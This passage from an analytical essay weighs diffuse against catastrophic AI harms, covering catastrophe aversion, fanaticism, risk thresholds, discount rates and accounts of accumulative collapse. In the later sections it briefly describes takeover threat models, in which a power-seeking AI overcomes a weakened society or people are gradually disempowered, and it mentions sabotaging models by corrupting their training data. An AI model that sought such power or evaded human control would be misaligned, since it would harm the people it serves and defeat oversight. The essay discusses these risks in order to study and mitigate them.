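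A study of nuclear power, however, found strong catastrophe aversion, perhaps because people dread nuclear accidents and have little control over them. Twenty-two senior French officials were also strongly averse, but they were responsible for local safety and may have been thinking about what their jobs required. An AI catastrophe may be more like a nuclear accident than a car crash in how much people dread it and how little they can control it, so applying the road safety results to Harm B is risky.

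The wording of a question can also reverse the answer. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One had a certain result, and the other was a gamble with the same expected number of deaths. When the description mentioned only deaths, 78% chose the gamble. When it mentioned only lives saved, 72% chose the certain result. Someone could therefore make the public appear catastrophe averse by choosing the right wording.

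All these choices were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 deaths. The psychologist Paul Slovic and others have suggested that larger death tolls produce "psychophysical numbing", in which each additional death makes less difference to how people feel. People may therefore see an accident that kills 1,000 as less than ten times as bad as one that kills 100.

If numbing is a failure of imagination, officials shouldn't copy it when they set policy. Correcting for it justifies raising the power back to 1, where every death counts equally, but not higher.

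Evidence about what moves people to act is of limited use in deciding whether to give disasters extra weight. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, which studies protest and public opinion, ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, lost jobs scored 58 and human extinction came last with 14. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that campaigners seeking public support for regulation should talk about harms closer to people's lives.

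These findings could help a campaigner write a leaflet, but they don't show that people think extinction is less bad than pollution. Someone might consider extinction far worse and still not sign a petition because they don't expect it to help.

### Reasons to let the worst case dominate

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes three problems that each cause 200 expected deaths:

- a 1 in a million chance that 200 million people will die
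- a 50% chance that 400 people will die
- the certain death of 200 people

Sunstein would deal with the risk to 200 million people first. He thinks that losing about two-thirds of the US population would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people, and he worries that governments will neglect the risk because its probability is so low.

The best support for this view is that the largest disasters also harm the survivors. Hospitals, farms and courts continue to work after 200 deaths, but they would probably collapse if 200 million Americans died, and many of the remaining people would suffer or die as a result. An analyst could count this extra harm separately, which is clearer than raising the death toll to a power to account for it. Doing both would count the same harm twice.

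Sunstein's argument is much weaker for Harm B. The COVID-19 pandemic killed many times more than 100,000 people, and governments and economies survived it. Harm B might also cause other damage, such as panic or lost trust in technology, but that damage would have to be more than ten times as bad as the deaths for Harm B to reach Harm A's total.

Extinction is different because nobody is left to recover or learn from the mistake. In 2004, the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner estimated its cost at $336 quadrillion by multiplying a future population of 12 billion by $28 million per life, a figure he set high to reflect the horror of the event. If that is right, even a 1 in 224 million yearly chance of extinction has the same expected cost as Harm A.

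Even a small reduction in extinction risk has a huge expected value without any extra weight. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), Timothy Gowers considers whether other mathematicians should work on AI safety. If they could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, he writes, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. At $13 million each, eight million lives are worth $104 trillion, or nearly 70,000 years of Harm A.

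### When the total has no limit

The economist Martin Weitzman took the argument further in 2009 with his "dismal theorem" about heavy-tailed losses, which he developed for climate change. To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, suppose an event that kills 1,000 people has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, and every tenfold increase in deaths makes the event ten times rarer.

| Deaths | Yearly chance | Expected deaths | Weighted with a power of 1.5 |
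|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 32 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 316 |
| 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 | 3,162 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 | 31,623 |

Each row adds one expected death, so the unweighted total keeps growing as long as the analyst can imagine larger disasters. With the extra weight, each row shown adds ten times as much as the one before. The total then depends almost entirely on the largest event, which also has the least evidence.

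In Weitzman's version, people don't know how spread out the possible losses are, and limited data can't rule out extreme ones. He also used a standard economic formula in which a loss becomes infinitely bad as people's consumption approaches zero. Under these assumptions, society should be willing to pay almost anything to reduce the risk of extreme losses, so Weitzman argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis couldn't handle that risk.

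Critics have mostly attacked the formula. Losses have a maximum, because a disaster can't kill more people than exist, so the total is finite. But the total may then depend heavily on the maximum the analyst chooses. Weitzman's result is therefore more useful as a warning that the calculation is sensitive to its assumptions than as a reason to spend everything on one risk.

The invented case avoids the difficulty by fixing Harm B's death toll at 100,000, but a real analyst couldn't be so sure of the number. If one in every hundred such events killed 100 million people instead, Harm B's expected cost would rise from $130 million to about $1.4 billion a year, nearly the same as Harm A's. That increase doesn't depend on giving disasters extra weight, so it is probably a better reason to take Harm B seriously than any choice of power.

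The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in 2015 that catastrophes have to be assessed together, even when an analyst has a good estimate for one of them, because preventing a major one changes how much a society has left and how much it would pay to prevent the others. Suppose preventing each of five possible disasters would cost a quarter of national income. Each measure might be worthwhile if it were the only one available, but approving all five separately would commit society to spending 125% of national income, which is impossible.

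### Should a tiny chance ever decide?

If there is no limit to how large the stakes can be, a low probability is never enough to dismiss a risk. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if a tiny chance of a large enough benefit can always outweigh a certain benefit, however good. Under such a theory, a lobbyist could defeat any plan to fix Harm A by describing a sufficiently terrible disaster that the same money might prevent.

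Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas explain in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* why this is hard to avoid. Suppose a rescuer is certain to save one life, but can trade that for a 99% chance of saving ten. The trade seems excellent, and so does each later one that again multiplies the lives by ten and keeps 99% of the previous chance of success. After 2,000 trades, the number of lives is unimaginably large, but the chance of saving anyone is about 1 in 540 million.

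The rescuer can accept this result, refuse one of the swaps despite its huge benefit, or deny that a series of improvements must lead to something better. Anyone who refuses to sacrifice a life to prevent headaches faces a similar choice.

Hayden Wilkinson accepts the result in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) because he thinks the alternatives are worse. For example, someone who rejects it must at some point treat two almost identical probabilities very differently, no matter how much more is at stake.

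Bradley Monton, by contrast, argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. In the eighteenth century, the French naturalist Buffon had already suggested ignoring anything less likely than 1 in 10,000, which was roughly a healthy 56-year-old man's chance of dying on a given day.

The main difficulty with a cut-off is that whether a risk falls below it depends on the period chosen. Harm B has a chance of exactly 1 in 10,000 over a year, 1 in 3.65 million over a day and about 1% over a century. Someone who applied Buffon's cut-off day by day would always ignore this risk, even though they would have good reason to worry about it over a lifetime. Splitting one disaster into several scenarios can have the same effect, because each scenario may fall below the cut-off even if their combined probability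 doesn't.

Governments use such cut-offs anyway. *Why De Minimis?* (Adler, 2007) describes them as a widespread feature of US risk regulation. Under one common version, regulators ignore a lifetime cancer risk below 1 in a million. By that standard, a regulator could ignore Harm B's risk to each user over one year, but not over 80 years, when it adds up to about 1 in 625,000.

The probabilities that people give for AI disasters are often not tiny. Franzen (2026), who is more worried about people using AI against one another, reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Anthropic's Evan Hubinger puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) pointed out that almost nobody would tolerate a 1 in 10 risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Someone who believes Hubinger's estimate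 can conclude that the risk matters without a theory that lets tiny probabilities of enormous harm dominate decisions.

Fanaticism is more of a problem for individual decisions. One mathematician who changes fields might reduce the probability of extinction by one in a billion. That would still save about eight lives in expectation, but the choice will almost certainly make no difference. Wilkinson and Monton disagree about whether expected lives like these should count in full.

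### Probability limits for AI

In a proposal written at GovAI, Koessler and colleagues call for AI companies to adopt risk thresholds. Unlike capability thresholds, these directly limit the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a company might decide that its model must not add more than a given number of percentage points to the yearly chance of a cyberattack that causes a given amount of damage.

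The company would then work backwards:

1. Set the highest acceptable risk.
2. Map the ways in which a model's abilities could lead to the harm.
3. Estimate the level of ability at which the risk would become too high without further safeguards.
4. Use that level to help set a capability threshold.

Staff would still rely mainly on capability tests when deciding whether to release a model, because they can measure capabilities more reliably than risk. The risk threshold would help them decide where to set the capability threshold. Koessler and colleagues also think a company could compare its risk estimates directly with the risk threshold, as other industries do, but only as one consideration among several.

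This approach lets a company measure different dangers in the same units. It might otherwise accept a much higher risk of death from cyberattacks than from biological weapons without realising it. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder to decide, once a model is ready, that whatever risk it poses must be acceptable. But a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to produce a low estimate of its risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could check the estimates, or that different outside experts could each estimate one step without seeing the total.

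How strict a limit is also depends on how many dangers it covers. The US once had separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and the blast. It replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about the same as the sum of the old limits. If an AI company set a separate limit for every scenario and didn't make each one stricter as the list grew, it could end up accepting a large total risk.

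Companies had made little progress by the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework 0% on whether it expressed its risk tolerance fully in numbers, because its severity figures had no probabilities attached. Jackson, Raman and colleagues still described thresholds for AI as largely qualitative or based on capabilities in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026). They argue that a phrase such as "meaningful uplift" identifies a real concern about biological weapons but is too vague to enforce consistently.

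A few people have suggested numerical limits. Campos and colleagues give the example of at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They offer this as an illustration of the form a limit could take, and think regulators should set the real one through a democratic process. A 10% chance would be extremely high by the standards of the nuclear or aviation industries, although damage to infrastructure could mean anything from a short power cut to a disaster.

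In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), the AI researcher Stuart Russell suggests a much stricter limit for extinction. He reasons that if people accept a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. According to NDTV, he has also called on governments to set acceptable levels for each type of consequence.

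Russell's limit is lenient compared with an F-N line. If a meltdown killed 1,000 people, extinction would kill about 8 million times as many. A line with a slope of −1 would require extinction to be 8 million times rarer than the meltdown, or about 1 in 80 trillion a year. Russell's limit requires it to be only 10 to 100 times rarer. Nobody could show that an AI system met a limit of 1 in 80 trillion, which may be a good reason not to extend these lines so far.

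The most detailed proposal so far is for cyberattacks. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimate the yearly harm from each type of attack with and without AI, add up the differences, and compare the total with $1 billion, the figure in California's SB 53. In their main calculation, a company offering a model that can carry out a whole attack would have to cut harmful access to about 1.5% of its level under open public access. This implies that public access would add roughly $67 billion of expected harm a year. Anterola and colleagues chose many of the inputs themselves and call the numbers illustrative.

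They also acknowledge comparing a yearly total with a legal figure for a single incident. The difference matters a great deal for diffuse harm. If a regulator applied a limit of $1 billion in expected harm a year to the invented case, Harm A would exceed it at $1.5 billion and Harm B would fall below it at $130 million. SB 53's single-incident rule can give the opposite result.

Anterola and colleagues base the lowest threshold they propose on a test result rather than the dollar figure. A model would reach it by completing a simulated 32-step attack on a company network at least some of the time, under fixed test conditions. Two models released in April 2026 had already done so: GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. For biological attacks, one way Harm B could happen, they found too little evidence to defend any number.

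## Harms that come later or build on one another

In the invented case, Harm A and Harm B are fixed yearly amounts. A loss in 2076 counts as much as a loss today, and no year's harm makes the next year's worse. Economists usually reject the first assumption and discount later harms. Several philosophers and AI researchers reject the second because they think small harms can weaken a society until an ordinary shock could destroy it. If they are right, a company that ignores diffuse harms to concentrate on catastrophes may make a catastrophe more likely.

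### What a discount rate does

A discount rate is the yearly percentage by which analysts reduce a future cost or benefit to compare it with a present one:

present value = future amount ÷ (1 + rate)^years

At a discount rate of 2% a year, $1 billion of harm in 50 years is worth $372 million today. At 3% it is worth $228 million, and at 7% it is worth $34 million. One way to make sense of the last figure is that $34 million invested today at 7% above inflation would grow to $1 billion in 50 years, enough to compensate the victims. This reasoning holds only if somebody invests the money, and the money can't compensate victims who have died.

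Some governments choose their rate with a formula named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who worked out the underlying theory in 1928:

discount rate = δ + (η × g)

- δ (delta) is pure time preference, the amount by which a benefit counts for less simply because it comes later.
- η (eta) measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone who has twice as much to spend. If η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much.
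- g is the yearly growth in what the average person consumes.

*Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026) gives the UK government's discount rate as an example: 1.5% + (1.0 × 2.0%) = 3.5%. More than half of this rate, the part in brackets, comes from the expectation that people will be richer in future.

That expectation is a problem when the harm is a long decline, because an analyst who discounts the decline at 3.5% is assuming that it won't happen. If people became 2% poorer every year, g would be −2% and the UK formula would give a rate of −0.5%, so later losses would count for slightly more than present ones.

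### Should later harms count for less just because they are later?

Most of the philosophical argument is about δ, the rate at which later welfare is discounted simply because it comes later. Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible". Derek Parfit objected that at a discount rate of 5% a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years.

The best-known dispute was about climate change. In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern set δ at 0.1%, solely to allow for the chance that humanity would not survive to enjoy the benefits. William Nordhaus used 1.5%, because he wanted the discount rate to match the returns people actually expect from investments. Their full discount rates were about 1.4% and 5.5%, so $1 billion of harm in 50 years was worth about $500 million to Stern and $69 million to Nordhaus. If Nordhaus had changed only his δ to match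 Stern's, his figure would have risen to about $134 million. Most of the gap came from η and g, which get less attention.

A very low δ also has awkward results. The economist Partha Dasgupta calculated that, in a simple economy with a 4% return on investment, Stern's values would require people to save 97.5% of what they produce for later generations. Raising η to 2 roughly halves that, so someone can avoid the absurd result without caring less about people born later. This seems better than raising δ, since η at least reflects a fact about money.

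The chance of extinction is a more defensible reason for a positive δ, but it needs care here. In the 2022 edition of the Green Book, the UK government's 1.5% rate combined 0.5% for impatience with 1% for events that could wipe out or drastically change a policy's returns. Officials who used that rate to assess a measure against such an event would partly be assuming that the measure fails.

### The official rates

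US agencies follow Circular A-4, the White House Office of Management and Budget's guide to regulatory analysis. Under the 2003 version, they use discount rates of both 3% and 7%. American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record* explains that 3% represents society's rate of time preference and 7% the average pre-tax return on private capital. The higher rate is meant for rules that take money from business investment, and the lower rate for rules that mainly reduce people's spending.

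In 2023 OMB proposed a single default discount rate of 1.7%. Cordes, one of eight peer reviewers, thought this falsely precise. It also relied on interest rates from a period when central bank policy had kept them unusually low. He suggested 3%, with 2% and 4% or 5% as alternatives. OMB settled on 2%. The revised circular applied to proposed rules from March 2024, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023).

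It lasted less than a year. In a January 2025 executive order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025), President Trump told OMB to revoke the 2023 version and reinstate the 2003 one. Cordes confirmed in February 2026 that the 2003 version was still in force, and no replacement seems to have appeared since. The rates that OMB (2026) published in March belong to a different circular and do not apply to regulatory analysis.

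An agency assessing a rule that would prevent $1 billion of AI harm 50 years from now would therefore report two values, $228 million at a 3% rate and $34 million at 7%. If the rule cost $100 million, it would pass at 3% but fail at 7%. The 2003 version also lets agencies add a lower rate if a rule has important effects on later generations. OMB's regulatory office, OIRA, uses only 7% to track costs and savings under the 2025 order. Its *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* counts a continuing cost of $200 million as $187 million if it starts in 2025 and $163 million if it starts in 2027.

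In the British government's 2022 Green Book, the discount rate for most effects was 3.5% for the first 30 years and fell in steps after that. The rate for risks to health and life started at 1.5%, because an extra year of healthy life doesn't become less valuable as people get richer. Under those rules, $1 billion of financial harm in 50 years was worth about $197 million, while $1 billion of harm to health was worth about half a billion. If Harm A and Harm B were both 50 years away, this method would reduce the value assigned to Harm A much more.

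Uncertainty about the right discount rate is another reason to lower it over time. Suppose 1% and 7% are equally likely to be correct. The present value of $1 billion in 50 years is either $608 million or $34 million, which averages $321 million. A single rate of 2.3%, well below the 4% midpoint, gives the same result. Over 100 years, the equivalent rate falls to 1.7%, because the high rate reduces the present value of distant harms almost to zero and the low rate determines most of the average. Cordes accepts that declining rates have support but warns that the exact schedule depends heavily on the assumed range.

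### Which harms shrink most

If Harm A and Harm B each continue at a constant yearly level, discounting leaves the ratio between them the same as in a single year. At a 3% discount rate, Harm A has a present value of $50 billion and Harm B about $4.3 billion if both continue forever.

Timing matters when one harm comes later than another. The next table compares four harms that each total $127.5 billion over 50 years.

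| When the harm happens | Share left at 2% | Share left at 3% | Share left at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.55 billion every year | 63% | 51% | 28% |
| $100 million in the first year, rising by $100 million every year | 53% | 39% | 15% |
| $12.75 billion a year, starting after 40 years | 41% | 26% | 5% |
| One disaster in year 50 | 37% | 23% | 3% |

Discounting gives less weight to any harm that comes late, whether it is diffuse or catastrophic. A diffuse harm that takes 40 years to appear, such as a gradual loss of the skills people need when their AI tools fail, is discounted almost as much as a disaster in year 50. A catastrophe that could happen next year is hardly discounted at all.

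In US practice, the present value of a future death also falls more slowly with time than that of a financial loss, because agencies raise the value of a statistical life as incomes grow. If that value rises by 1% a year and the discount rate is 3%, a death in 50 years counts 38% as much as a death today, while a financial loss in 50 years counts 23% as much as the same loss today.

### How much would ordinary cost-benefit analysis spend on catastrophe?

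If an AI catastrophe is possible within a decade or two, discounting gives little reason to dismiss it. Even at an annual discount rate of 7%, a harm ten years away counts for about half as much as the same harm today. The economist Charles Jones has built two models of how much danger a society should accept and how much it should spend to reduce it.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of human extinction each year people use it. Society can stop at any time and keep what it has gained. It should stop when another year's growth is no longer worth another year's risk, and that point depends mainly on η, the same quantity as in the Ramsey formula.

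| η | Years of using AI | Growth in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

With η at 1, each doubling of consumption is worth as much to people as the last, so they keep risking their lives for more. With η at 2 or 3, they soon have most of what money can give them and would rather not take the risk. Small disagreements about η, which look technical when officials set a discount rate, can therefore determine whether a one in three chance of extinction is acceptable. Jones also finds that people would accept much more risk if AI lengthened their lives, since they would be risking their lives to gain more years rather than more money.

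In that model, stopping is the only way to make AI safer. Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) adds spending on safety. If a statistical life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US output per person. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or roughly 6% of output. Jones compares this with COVID-19, when by his estimate the US gave up about 4% of its output to address a death risk of around 0.3%.

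These calculations assume that the spending works. Jones varies how effective it is, how large the risk is and when it might strike. In most of his simulations, the best level of spending is still at least 1% of output a year. He doesn't count future generations, which makes the result harder to dismiss as a product of unusual moral views.

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make a similar case in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023). They are partly arguing with longtermists, who think effects on the very long-term future matter most. If everyone who might ever live counts in full, almost any sacrifice by people alive today is worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley think a democratic government can't act on that view. They say it doesn't need to, because saving its present citizens' lives is reason enough to prevent catastrophes.

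They estimate that the US could reduce the risk of catastrophes, including nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, by at least 0.1 percentage points over a decade for less than $400 billion. For about 340 million Americans, that is 340,000 deaths avoided on average. If each avoided death is valued at $13 million, the benefit is $4.4 trillion, 11 times the cost. The spending would break even if it reduced the risk by about 0.009 percentage points.

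The estimate of 0.1 points is the weak part of the argument, because it is a judgement about measures nobody has tried on this scale. The conclusion would reverse only if the estimate were 11 times too high, but errors of that size are common in this field. Some measures would also fail the test even if they worked. Shulman and Thornley give the example of refuges that would let a few people survive and rebuild. Refuges do little for most people alive today, so the two would fund them only as far as citizens are willing to pay for humanity's long-term prospects.

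The same method gives Harm B a much smaller budget, at most $130 million a year. Cost-benefit analysis can support very large spending on catastrophes, but only in proportion to their probability and size.

### Three accounts of how small harms become a catastrophe

All of these calculations treat a catastrophe as a separate event with its own probability. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, the philosopher who criticised company safety policies, thinks this leaves out a second kind of danger. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an "accumulative" one. The accumulative kind develops in roughly these steps:

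1. Many different AI systems cause disruptions, none of them severe enough to threaten a whole society.
2. The disruptions spread through connected parts of society, such as markets, politics and the armed forces.
3. They make one another worse. For example, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance.
4. Society becomes less able to correct itself.
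5. A further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible, household devices are easy to hack, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, distrust prevents governments from restoring order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

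The scenario could support her argument better. She writes that a "modest perturbation" could bring down a weakened society, but simultaneous attacks on three continents would be a disaster for a healthy one too. A better illustration would use a shock that people have survived before, such as an ordinary recession or a bad flu season.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a path that needs no final shock. They start from the idea that economies, cultures and governments serve people for two reasons. People steer them directly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and these systems also depend on people's work and thinking. AI could weaken both:

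1. AI does more of the work, so companies and governments need people less.
2. Any company or country that holds back risks losing to competitors that don't.
3. People lose influence in one area and then have less of it elsewhere. Someone without a wage has less power as a consumer, and a government that gets its taxes from AI companies has less reason to please voters.
4. Eventually people can no longer get their influence back, even though no AI system ever tried to seize power.

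Normally the economy, government and culture can correct one another. Voters can make a government restrain companies, and changing public attitudes can put pressure on both. Kulveit and colleagues worry that this protection fails if all three need people less at the same time. Officials would rely on AI for advice about an economy that runs on AI, while AI-made content shaped what voters wanted.

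A third account breaks the argument into claims that someone can check separately. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, argues that AI will cause several distinct harms, that these will do much more damage together than separately, and that the combined damage could amount to an existential catastrophe. In support of the second claim, he describes four ways in which one harm could leave a society less able to deal with others:

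- Unemployment and inequality turn people against the existing order, and the resulting conflict weakens the state.
- Responding to repeated attacks and accidents uses up money, staff and attention. COVID-19 did this to the UK's health service, which at times had little capacity left for anything else.
- Rich people can buy protection from many of the harms, so the people with most power to act have the least reason to.
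- Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what the problem is.

From there Bales sees three routes to catastrophe. A few people or states could gain lasting control, society could hand so many decisions to AI systems that nobody is in charge, or a power-seeking AI could take over a society too weak to stop it. The last route makes small harms relevant even to someone who worries only about a takeover, because a less capable AI system could defeat a society that is already divided and exhausted.

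Bales aims only to show that a polycrisis is plausible enough to study, and he deliberately concentrates on how things could go wrong. He mentions that harms can also offset one another, for example if a dramatic accident leads to better regulation. His argument supports including interactions between harms in a list of risks, but it gives no basis for estimating their probability.

### Why adding up the harms fails

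A simple invented model shows what goes wrong when an analyst adds up harms of this kind. Suppose a society's resilience starts at 100 and falls by 2 points a year because of many small AI harms. A shock larger than its resilience causes a collapse. Each year, the chance of a shock above 100 is 1 in 10,000, and the chance of a shock above 40 is 1 in 100. Between those levels, each 30 points of lost resilience makes a collapse ten times as likely.

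| Years from now | Resilience | Yearly chance of collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 15 | 70 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30 | 40 | 1 in 100 |

After 30 years the yearly risk has risen a hundredfold, although shocks are no more common or severe than before. The chance of a collapse during those years is about 7%, compared with 0.3% if resilience had stayed at 100. Anyone who investigated a collapse would probably blame the shock rather than the loss of resilience.

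Suppose that a collapse would cost $10 trillion, and that 30 different companies each caused one of the 2-point losses. By year 30, the extra expected harm is $99 billion a year. The two obvious ways to divide this harm among the companies both give the wrong total.

An analyst could assess each company as if the rest of society were healthy. Lowering resilience from 100 to 98 adds $166 million a year to the expected harm, or $5 billion when multiplied by all 30 companies. Or the analyst could ask how much safer society would be in year 30 if one company had done no damage. Resilience would be 42 instead of 40, which would reduce the expected harm by $14 billion a year, or $427 billion when multiplied by 30. Each company's effect depends on what the other 29 have done, so adding up separate assessments can't give the correct total, even if each is accurate.

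Company policies and impact assessments most resemble the $166 million calculation, because staff assess one model or project and take the rest of the world as given. The $14 billion figure is the better guide to whether a company should stop, since it measures the difference stopping would make. But no company can calculate it without knowing how much damage everyone else is doing.

A similar problem affects the precautionary principle, the idea that decision-makers should avoid options with a serious enough chance of very grave harm. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh explains that the result depends on how many decisions one considers together. The principle permits releasing one more AI system, because this adds very little risk and may do a lot of good, but it could forbid all such releases taken together. It doesn't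 specify how to group decisions, and Vredenburgh expects politicians to consider them one at a time, as they often have with climate change.

Discounting makes early action look even less worthwhile. In the model, most of the benefit of protecting 2 points of resilience today comes decades later, when resilience is low. At a 7% discount rate, a benefit in year 30 counts for 13% of its value, compared with 55% at 2%. With a high rate, protection looks worthwhile only when its benefit is near, and by then most of the damage has already happened.

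### Would people let it happen?

The model's least realistic assumption is that nobody repairs the damage. If the society recovered 2 points of resilience a year, resilience would stay at 100 and the risk would never rise. If it recovered 1 point a year, resilience would be 70 after 30 years and the risk would be ten times its original level instead of a hundred times.

Jedlička's main criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) is that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe only feedback that makes things worse, and treat people as onlookers while their society declines. Workers organised against past technologies. Textile workers in England broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers later attacked threshing machines. Jedlička sees early signs of similar resistance to AI, including strikes and union bargaining by writers, hunger strikes, and attempts to sabotage models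 by corrupting their training data. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier groups.

He also doubts that the decline would be the same everywhere. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the US, and China's government has tighter control over how companies use AI. A global and permanent loss of influence would have to happen despite all of these different institutions.

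Jedlička somewhat overstates what the others leave out. Kasirzadeh mentions citizens who resist surveillance, though in her account their resistance only provokes more surveillance, and she allows for partial recoveries. Jedlička himself reports that Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt but expect AI-equipped security forces to contain it. He and the others disagree mainly about whether resistance would work. The machine-breakers are not an encouraging example, since they delayed the machines only briefly.

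Resistance could also be dangerous. Jedlička thinks the expectation of advanced AI might itself cause a sudden social upheaval that sets people who depend on the AI industry against people who have lost their jobs or independence. In the model's terms, protest might slow the loss of resilience but make large shocks more common. He gives good reasons to doubt that people will lose power smoothly, but those aren't reasons to expect a safe outcome.

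A society's ability to repair damage may also depend on its resilience, as Bales's four mechanisms suggest. Suppose it can repair 2 points a year when its resilience is 100, 1.6 points when its resilience is 80, and so on in proportion. At 100, it keeps up with the damage indefinitely. If one bad year lowers its resilience to 80, its resilience then starts to fall further, slowly at first, and after another 30 years is about 64. A society that has kept up with damage for decades can therefore begin to decline after a single shock.

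Many civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, which is somewhat reassuring. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 spread from one region to the rest of the world and disrupted economies and supply chains. But those economies recovered, so the pandemic is weak evidence for irreversible collapse. Connections also let countries send each other vaccines, food and money. Whether a connected world is more fragile probably depends on whether the same shock hits everybody at once.

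### Can anyone test these accounts?

A slow decline is hard to distinguish from ordinary setbacks, and nobody can rerun history to check. Kasirzadeh argues that the complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, with separate bodies watching different sectors and sharing their findings. She also suggests computer simulations. Both proposals are sensible, but neither has yet produced a result that could prove her wrong.

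Banking offers a partial precedent. Vredenburgh describes how banks gradually held less cash in reserve before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that ran short of cash could borrow from another, so banks still coped with ordinary shocks and nothing went wrong that would have led to stricter rules. After the crisis, central banks made more use of stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would survive a shock such as a sharp fall in house prices. A government could similarly test whether hospitals or benefit offices could still work if a widely used AI model failed for a week.

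The comparison with banks is limited because a bank's reserves are recorded in its accounts, while a society's resilience has no agreed measure and nobody knows how low it can safely go. Stress tests are likely to be most useful for specific services and much less useful for trust or political influence.

Another approach is to write down the path and look for evidence of each step. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) does this for one version of gradual disempowerment: AI becomes more capable, people use it widely, it replaces workers, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. Researchers can at least measure the middle steps. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues used US payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative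 to less exposed jobs. That is some evidence of replacement among one group of workers, though other causes may have contributed. It does not show that people have lost political influence, or that they couldn't regain it.

The path also shows where governments could intervene. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* places much of this intervention late in the path, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's basic needs are met. Companies can do little about either by testing their models before release.

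### Could any harm count?

If a small harm matters because it weakens society, almost anyone can claim that the harm they care about is a step towards catastrophe. If a framework included every such harm, it could not be used to set priorities. Kasirzadeh partly addresses this problem by limiting her hypothesis to "critically significant" social risks and accepting that many others have no existential implications. But she leaves open how to set the critical thresholds, so the limit is hard to apply.

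Bales's four mechanisms give a more practical test. An assessor could require anyone making the claim to name what the harm uses up, such as household savings, spare hospital capacity or trust in election results, and how they would measure it. Harm A wouldn't pass on its size alone, since $1.5 billion a year is tiny compared with what 500 million people spend. It might pass if the same 10 million poor households lost $150 every year and had no savings left when a recession came, or if enough users stopped believing accurate warnings in an emergency. A survey could check for both, and a developer that found neither would have good reason to treat Harm A as an ordinary financial loss.

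## Checking which kinds of harm are left out

A developer that surveys its users about lost savings and lost trust will find only the harms it thought to include. One way to find others is to check the framework against a broad list of harms that somebody else has written. Many researchers use the list in *The AI risk repository* (2024), which a team at MIT compiled from dozens of earlier frameworks. The list has 24 types of risk, including discrimination, fraud, environmental harm, weapons, misaligned AI and the welfare of AI systems themselves.

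### Naming, measuring and deciding

An auditor can work through the list in four steps:

1. Note whether the framework names each harm.
2. Find out whether anyone measures it, and how.
3. Find out whether a bad result could change a decision, for example by delaying a release.
4. Compare the gaps with evidence of harm that has already happened.

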